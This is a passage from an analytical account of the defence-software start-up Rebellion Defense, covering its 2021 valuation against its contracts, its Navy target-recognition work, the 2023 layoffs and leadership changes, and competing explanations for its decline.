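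Rebellion told Vox that it had "paying customers across all of our products" and was growing fast, but did not identify the customers or say how much they paid. Three of the seven unnamed former employees who supplied most of the criticism confirmed part of this, saying that Nova worked. They had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Two of the seven said that no unit in the field was using any Rebellion product operationally, which the company disputed. Both accounts could be nearly right, since a military school can buy a licence without any ship or squadron relying on the software.

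The comparison with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, goes too far. A former Rebellion employee made the comparison when speaking to Vox, and *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, repeated it in its introduction. Theranos sold tests that did not work. Vox's sources said Rebellion was disorganised and exaggerated its AI, but they did not accuse it of faking results.

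The best clue to how much work the public totals missed is a figure that Forbes got from insiders, who put the total value of the company's contracts for 2023 at about $20 million. The insiders presumably counted classified, foreign and subcontracted work as well as public contracts. If so, the public totals missed well over half of the business, and Rebellion was right that they were misleading. But $20 million is still only a fifth of what the specialists thought necessary, and the valuation was about 58 times the contract total. The multiple of annual revenue was probably higher still, because a contract's total value may be paid over several years.

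Investors could base the $1.15 billion valuation on Rebellion's expected growth rather than its sales in 2021 or 2022. The company was two years old at the round, and each sale could take eighteen months. If its public contracts had doubled every year from $5.5 million in 2022, they would have passed $100 million in 2027, and young software companies sometimes grow that fast. At the start of 2023, Lynch forecast between $50 million and almost $100 million in contracts for that year alone. The top of his range would have brought the company close to the specialists' figure four years sooner than annual doubling.

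The contracts did not support the valuation when investors agreed to it, and everyone involved must have known that. The investors were betting on rapid growth. That bet may have been reasonable, but by the end of 2023 Rebellion was well behind, even going by the insiders' figure. A large Pentagon contract its leaders had been counting on had fallen through by March of that year.

### Navy and Air Force work from 2024

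Rebellion won more work under FitzGerald, most of it from the Navy. In February 2024 it joined Project Overmatch, the Navy's part of a Pentagon effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services so that the best-placed unit can fire first. According to *Rebellion to supply software for Navy’s secretive Project Overmatch* (Demarest, 2024), the company was to spend six months writing custom software and looking for tasks that the Navy could automate. The Navy had asked for $192 million for the whole programme that year. Rebellion's share is not public. It was a subcontractor to another firm, Fuse, according to *Rebellion Defense to Develop Software for US Navy’s Project Overmatch* (Potomac Officers Club, 2024).

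Another subcontract came from the Air Force in April 2024. Rebellion Defense said Nova would continuously test the web applications on Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud-computing platform. It again did not say how much the subcontract was worth. Cloud One would have been a good place to sell Nova, since many Air Force programmes keep their software there and one agreement could reach all of them.

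The most important award was for Iris. In March 2024, after a competition, the Navy office that upgrades ships' combat systems chose Rebellion to develop software for recognising targets. Rebellion announced the award on 1 May. The Navy used an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes without following most of its usual purchasing rules. The agreement covered two prototype phases followed by a production phase. It was close to ideal for a company that had complained for years about slow procurement, because a successful prototype could lead to a production order without another competition.

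In April 2025 the Navy extended the agreement by 14 months, for a sum that neither side disclosed. The aim was to test Iris on two warships in 2026. Rebellion's engineers were asking sailors for advice, and had to make Iris work with the Ship Self-Defense System and the Aegis Combat System, which guides the air defences of American destroyers. FitzGerald told Defense One that the company would "be able to do testing on ships in 2026". A Navy official said only that the service was "pursuing testing plans".

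The extension is the best evidence in Rebellion's favour. After seeing a year of work on Iris, the Navy chose to pay for more, whereas earlier customers had reportedly let their trials lapse. Rebellion called the extension its third Navy contract win in a year, which is a little generous, since the three were the six-month Overmatch job, the target-recognition award and the extension of that award. All known work on Iris was still at the prototype stage. The large sums in military software come with production, when the Navy would put a program on dozens of ships and pay for it every year.

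There is no sign of a production order. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, dates Rebellion's most recent award to 6 March 2024, in a profile that includes a company registration from July 2025. The March 2024 date fits the original Navy award. The 14-month extension would have ended around June 2026, and neither the Navy nor the company seems to have published results from the ship tests.

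The company also got onto two official lists that make it easier for government agencies to buy its products. In early 2024 it joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue that lets federal agencies order at prices agreed in advance. In February 2025 the Pentagon marked Iris as "awardable" on Tradewinds, its online marketplace for AI. Rebellion Defense included both listings in its company news alongside the contracts, but neither commits an agency to spend anything.

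After the April 2025 extension, Rebellion Defense's website advertised Iris and a custom engineering service but no longer showed Nova, the product that former employees had praised. By 2026 Iris had become a console for displaying and controlling what other products detect. In *Modular multi-band radar*, the company offers Iris with a small radar called ARGUS and a program called PRISM that combines the data. The company says that PRISM classifies threats with 99.7% accuracy, but it does not give the test conditions, and the figure means little without them.

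### Any later price

No later funding round is known. Rebellion's news list, which runs to April 2025, doesn't include one, and TexAu's *How Much Did Rebellion Defense Raise?*, a profile on a business-data site, still lists the September 2021 round as the latest.

Forge's *Rebellion Defense IPO*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, shows an undated figure of $1.19 billion, slightly more than the $1.15 billion reported in 2021. The figure is probably another estimate of the Series B valuation, because nothing the company did afterwards would explain a higher price.

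No investor has publicly marked down its stake in Rebellion, but this is weak evidence that the stakes held their value. Venture firms regularly estimate what their holdings are worth, but they usually report those estimates only to their own investors. Insight or Venrock could have written Rebellion down to almost nothing in 2023 without outsiders hearing of it.

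## Layoffs, new chief executives and the competing explanations

In the year after its Series B, Rebellion grew from about 160 employees to about 300. Over the following year it dismissed most of its British employees, laid off about 90 more and changed its chief executive. The company said the Pentagon had been too slow to adopt new technology. Former employees blamed the managers, and the investor Joseph Malchow blamed the decision to build products only for the Pentagon.

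### The cuts and the changes at the top

Rebellion had about 300 staff in September 2022, when David Recordon came back from the White House to be its chief technology officer. Vox reported that the company laid off most of its UK staff that autumn. Oliver Lewis, the British co-founder, stopped calling himself UK chair on LinkedIn, and Bob Daigle, the chief operating officer, no longer appeared on the company's website.

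On 20 March 2023, Rebellion announced a follow-on contract with Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose chief information officer called the company "a critical addition to the defence technology eco-system in the U.K." By then the company had few staff left in Britain, and it closed its British business later that year.

Employees heard at a staff meeting the same month that a large Pentagon contract had not come. About 90 of them lost their jobs in April, equal to 30% of the September headcount and a larger share of the staff still employed by then. Rebellion Defense's post about the layoffs, "A Difficult Decision for Rebellion", is dated 27 April 2023, though a jobs site wrongly places them in 2025.

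Lynch stepped down as chief executive in May. Barry Sowerwine, a longtime adviser to the company, replaced him on an interim basis, and Ben FitzGerald, who had invested in 2019, became executive chairman. Lynch stayed on as an adviser and interim chief strategy officer until 20 September. He told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* that he was "ready to tackle new endeavors" and was still one of the largest shareholders. He also praised his successors, which his stake in the company gave him good reason to do.

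FitzGerald became chief executive on 1 January 2024. Rebellion Defense (2023) said that the board had endorsed him unanimously after a "comprehensive search", and that Sowerwine would become a director. FitzGerald was a partner at James Murdoch's investment firm, Lupa Systems, which had invested in Rebellion, and he kept that post after taking the job, according to Rebellion Defense's *Our Team*. He was also well qualified, having helped to reorganise the Pentagon's purchasing and, before that, worked on procurement law for the Senate Armed Services Committee (Defense News, *Ben FitzGerald named CEO at software specialist Rebellion Defense*, 2023).

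### What became of the company

Rebellion appears to be still in business, under a different name and with different products. A listing on the recruitment site Remote First Jobs calls it Rebellion Industries and describes a "Sensor OS" made up of radars and the software that combines and displays their data. The company's old website is now at an address marked as archived in 2026, but that site already showed the new products, so the label seems to mean only that the company replaced the site.

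On that older site, Rebellion Defense called itself "an old name given new meaning" and a "newly-formed alliance" of military veterans, academics and engineers, some of them from the Navy's Aegis system. It also wrote about machining metal, though it had once sold only software. Three press releases on Rebellion Defense's site, the oldest from February 2024, were last edited at the same second on 17 December 2025. Someone was evidently reworking the site then, so the relaunch probably dates from around that time.

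"Newly-formed alliance" could mean that Rebellion merged with a radar company, that a new owner bought the name, or just that the company hired some new people. The company mentioned no sale or merger in the relaunch text, and it is unclear who owns and runs it now. FitzGerald was still chief executive in April 2025.

Rebellion Defense is probably much smaller than it was in 2022. An undated profile on Built In lists 50 employees, a sixth of the number that year, but recruitment sites often leave such figures unchanged for years.

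### The company's explanation: a slow customer

FitzGerald made the company's case well in November 2023, when he told Defense One that start-ups become safe only when they win production contracts "with Big Army, Big Navy", meaning the services' main purchasing offices. The Pentagon has plenty of research money for trying out new products, but to buy one in quantity it usually needs a programme with its own money in the defence budget, which officials draw up long before Congress votes on it. The vote is often late. When FitzGerald spoke, Congress had not passed a budget for the 2024 financial year, which had begun on 1 October, and the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes under the stopgap laws that fill such gaps. A start-up can therefore run out of money before the Navy can buy a product it likes.

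Security approval also takes time. In February 2024, more than four years after the company started, Rebellion Defense was still presenting Nova's provisional permission from the Pentagon to test its networks as recent news.

All this helps explain why sales came late, but not why the company hired so many people before it had them. The founders knew how the Pentagon bought things, had told investors that this was their advantage, and expected a sale to take up to eighteen months. On that timetable, every contract due in 2023 should have been under discussion by the middle of 2022, so Lynch should have had a fair idea of what was coming when he forecast $50 million to almost $100 million in contracts for the year. Insiders told Forbes that the total was about $20 million.

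A rough calculation shows how much depended on the forecast. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, which is a guess, 300 people would have cost $75 million. With $20 million in revenue, the company would have spent $55 million of its investors' money in a year and the whole Series B in less than three. With revenue at the top of Lynch's range, it would have made a profit. Venture capital had become harder to raise since 2021, so the company could not rely on another round to cover the difference.

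In Lynch's defence, a software company has to hire engineers before it has much to sell, and investors who value a two-year-old company at $1.15 billion expect it to grow quickly. Which explanation is right depends on why the big contract never came. If Congress or the Pentagon held up the money, the company's explanation is reasonable, but if the customer chose a competitor or decided that the software wasn't ready, the former employees are closer to the truth. The company has not publicly settled the question.

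#### Other companies with the same customer

Slow procurement evidently doesn't stop every start-up. Anduril, a weapons maker two years older than Rebellion, has grown enormously while also selling to the Pentagon. Fortune's *Inside Anduril* (2026) described it as a $31 billion company that was selling the Pentagon drones, missiles and software.

Anduril is an imperfect comparison because it sells weapons, which the armed forces have always bought and know how to budget for. Anduril can include its software in the price of a drone, while Rebellion had to persuade the Navy to pay separately for a program that would run on a ship full of other contractors' systems. Rebellion's move into radar suggests that its present leaders see the advantage of selling hardware.

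Software companies are a fairer test. Two Six Technologies had about nineteen times Rebellion's public contracts in 2022, so the Pentagon was buying software, although Two Six may have had longer to build its business. Palantir, a much older data-analysis company, got around part of the problem by selling to the big defence contractors. Its chief technology officer told investors in late 2023 that the best way to disrupt those contractors was to turn them into customers, Defense One reported. Rebellion had worked under other contractors since its Maven subcontract in 2021, and it took more subcontracts in 2024.

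The boom in defence investment is weaker evidence against the company than it looks. Venture investment in defence technology reached a record $49.9 billion in 2025, 83% more than the year before, according to *Boots off the ground*, an article by the international law firm White & Case. That implies about $27 billion for 2024, more than ten times what PitchBook counted for American defence start-ups, so the law firm must be using a much broader definition. The money came from investors, and most of it arrived after Rebellion's layoffs. It shows that investors expect the Pentagon to buy more from start-ups, which is what Rebellion's investors expected in 2021. An analyst cited in Ruitenberg's *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) said the companies would now have to prove they could turn the funding into production at scale.

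### The former employees' explanation: bad management

Seven former employees told Vox in 2022 that the company was disorganised and that its managers would not listen. Their main charges are below, with the company's replies to Vox.

| Charge | Company's reply |
|---|---|
| Many products were undeveloped because of mismanagement | Its technology was "proven" |
| People who challenged the managers' views lost their jobs | 70% of staff said in an anonymous survey that they felt free to speak their minds |
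| Staff shared classified material in unsecured Slack channels and Google documents | It "strictly complies with applicable government regulations" |
| Managers ignored women's views in meetings and did nothing about remarks that verged on racism | It "does not condone inappropriate behavior"; 80% of its product leaders came from under-represented groups |
| Leaders would not promise to refuse customers such as police forces or Saudi Arabia | It sent Vox a page of ethical principles from its website |

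The second charge matters most to the business. If engineers were afraid to tell managers that a product wasn't ready, the managers would have made confident forecasts and been surprised when customers didn't buy, which is roughly what happened in 2023. The company's survey is weak evidence against the charge, because 30% of the staff did not say they felt free to speak. Still, the 70% who did are hard to reconcile with a workplace where any criticism got people fired.

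Staff also learned at a company meeting that Lynch and Camarillo had been a couple since before they founded the company. Camarillo was head of talent for two years, so an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might have had to take it to his partner. Vox printed no reply from the company on this point.

The security allegation is the most serious in itself, since a contractor that mishandles secrets can lose its right to work with them. Vox did not say how much material was involved or how secret it was, and the company disputed the account. Four months after the article, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is about as careful with secrets as any agency, placed a follow-on order for Nova. This is mildly reassuring, though the agency may have known no more than Vox had published.

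The lack of firm limits on customers worried staff, but it can't explain weak sales, because a company that refuses nobody has more potential customers. Rebellion's website said that it worked with the military and intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain and "allied nations", without naming the allies. One former employee recalled a large board in the office for demonstrating facial recognition, which showed mostly people of colour, especially Middle Easterners. The employee, who looked more like the people on the board than like colleagues, felt "gross" about the work. Jathan Sadowski, a technology researcher at Monash University in Australia, told Vox that such software could endanger the soldiers who used it as well as its targets.

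Vox also cited LinkedIn data showing that the median employee had been at the company for about a year. This is poor evidence of unhappiness, because a company that grows from 160 people to 300 in a year has at least 140 who have been there less than a year, nearly half the total, even if nobody leaves.

#### How far to trust them

Readers can't check who the seven were, whether they lost their jobs in the cuts, or how many of them saw each thing they described. They were also a small fraction of the several hundred people who had worked there. Anonymity is understandable for people who want to keep working in a small, secretive industry, but it means that a charge made by only one or two of them, such as the one about remarks on race, remains an allegation.

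The general account the seven gave deserves more trust, because they could not have invented it to fit later events. Vox published it in December 2022, after the British cuts but three months before the staff meeting about the missing contract and four months before the main layoffs.

The company's best reply is that it grew during the restructuring. When it announced FitzGerald's appointment, Rebellion Defense said that Sowerwine had led a 50% increase in annual revenue. A month earlier, Defense One had reported a 50% increase in "annual contract value". Annual contract value is what signed contracts are worth per year, while revenue is what a company has earned for work already done. Both could have risen by half, but it seems more likely that the company was using one figure loosely for both.

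It gave no amount in dollars. If the $20 million that insiders reported for 2023 was the result of the increase, the previous year's figure was about $13 million and the gain about $7 million. That is respectable for a company in the middle of layoffs and shows that some agencies wanted the products, but it is far below Lynch's forecast.

Sowerwine deserves only part of the credit, since the British and nuclear-agency orders both came before he took over in May. If contracts grew in a year when the company lost a third or more of its staff, it had probably been employing more people than its sales required. The growth therefore supports both the former employees' complaint about management and the company's claim that its products were good. The cuts may still have harmed the company, because with such long sales cycles the effect of losing engineers in 2023 would appear in later years.

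### Malchow's explanation: the wrong business

Malchow told Vox that companies built only for the Pentagon were "self-evidently bad ideas". The events of 2023 fit his view better than anything known when Vox quoted him. Rebellion had no civilian sales to fall back on, and it laid off about 90 people the month after telling staff that one contract had not come through. Civilian buyers can sign up and cancel quickly, so they would also have shown Rebellion sooner whether its products were any good.

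"Self-evidently" is too strong, however, because Anduril, a $31 billion company, relies mainly on military orders. A company with a single customer can survive late orders if it keeps its costs low enough, and Rebellion's founders had asked their investors to wait longer for returns for that reason. They then spent the money on a payroll too large to sustain while orders were late. Civilian sales would have reduced the damage, but they would not have finished the undeveloped products, and pursuing those sales might have delayed the work further.

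The company's current leaders have partly sided with Malchow. Rebellion Defense now offers the Sensor OS for "commercial and defense needs". But it has dropped Nova, which would have been the easiest of its earlier products to sell to civilians, since banks and hospitals also need to know whether an attacker can get into their networks.
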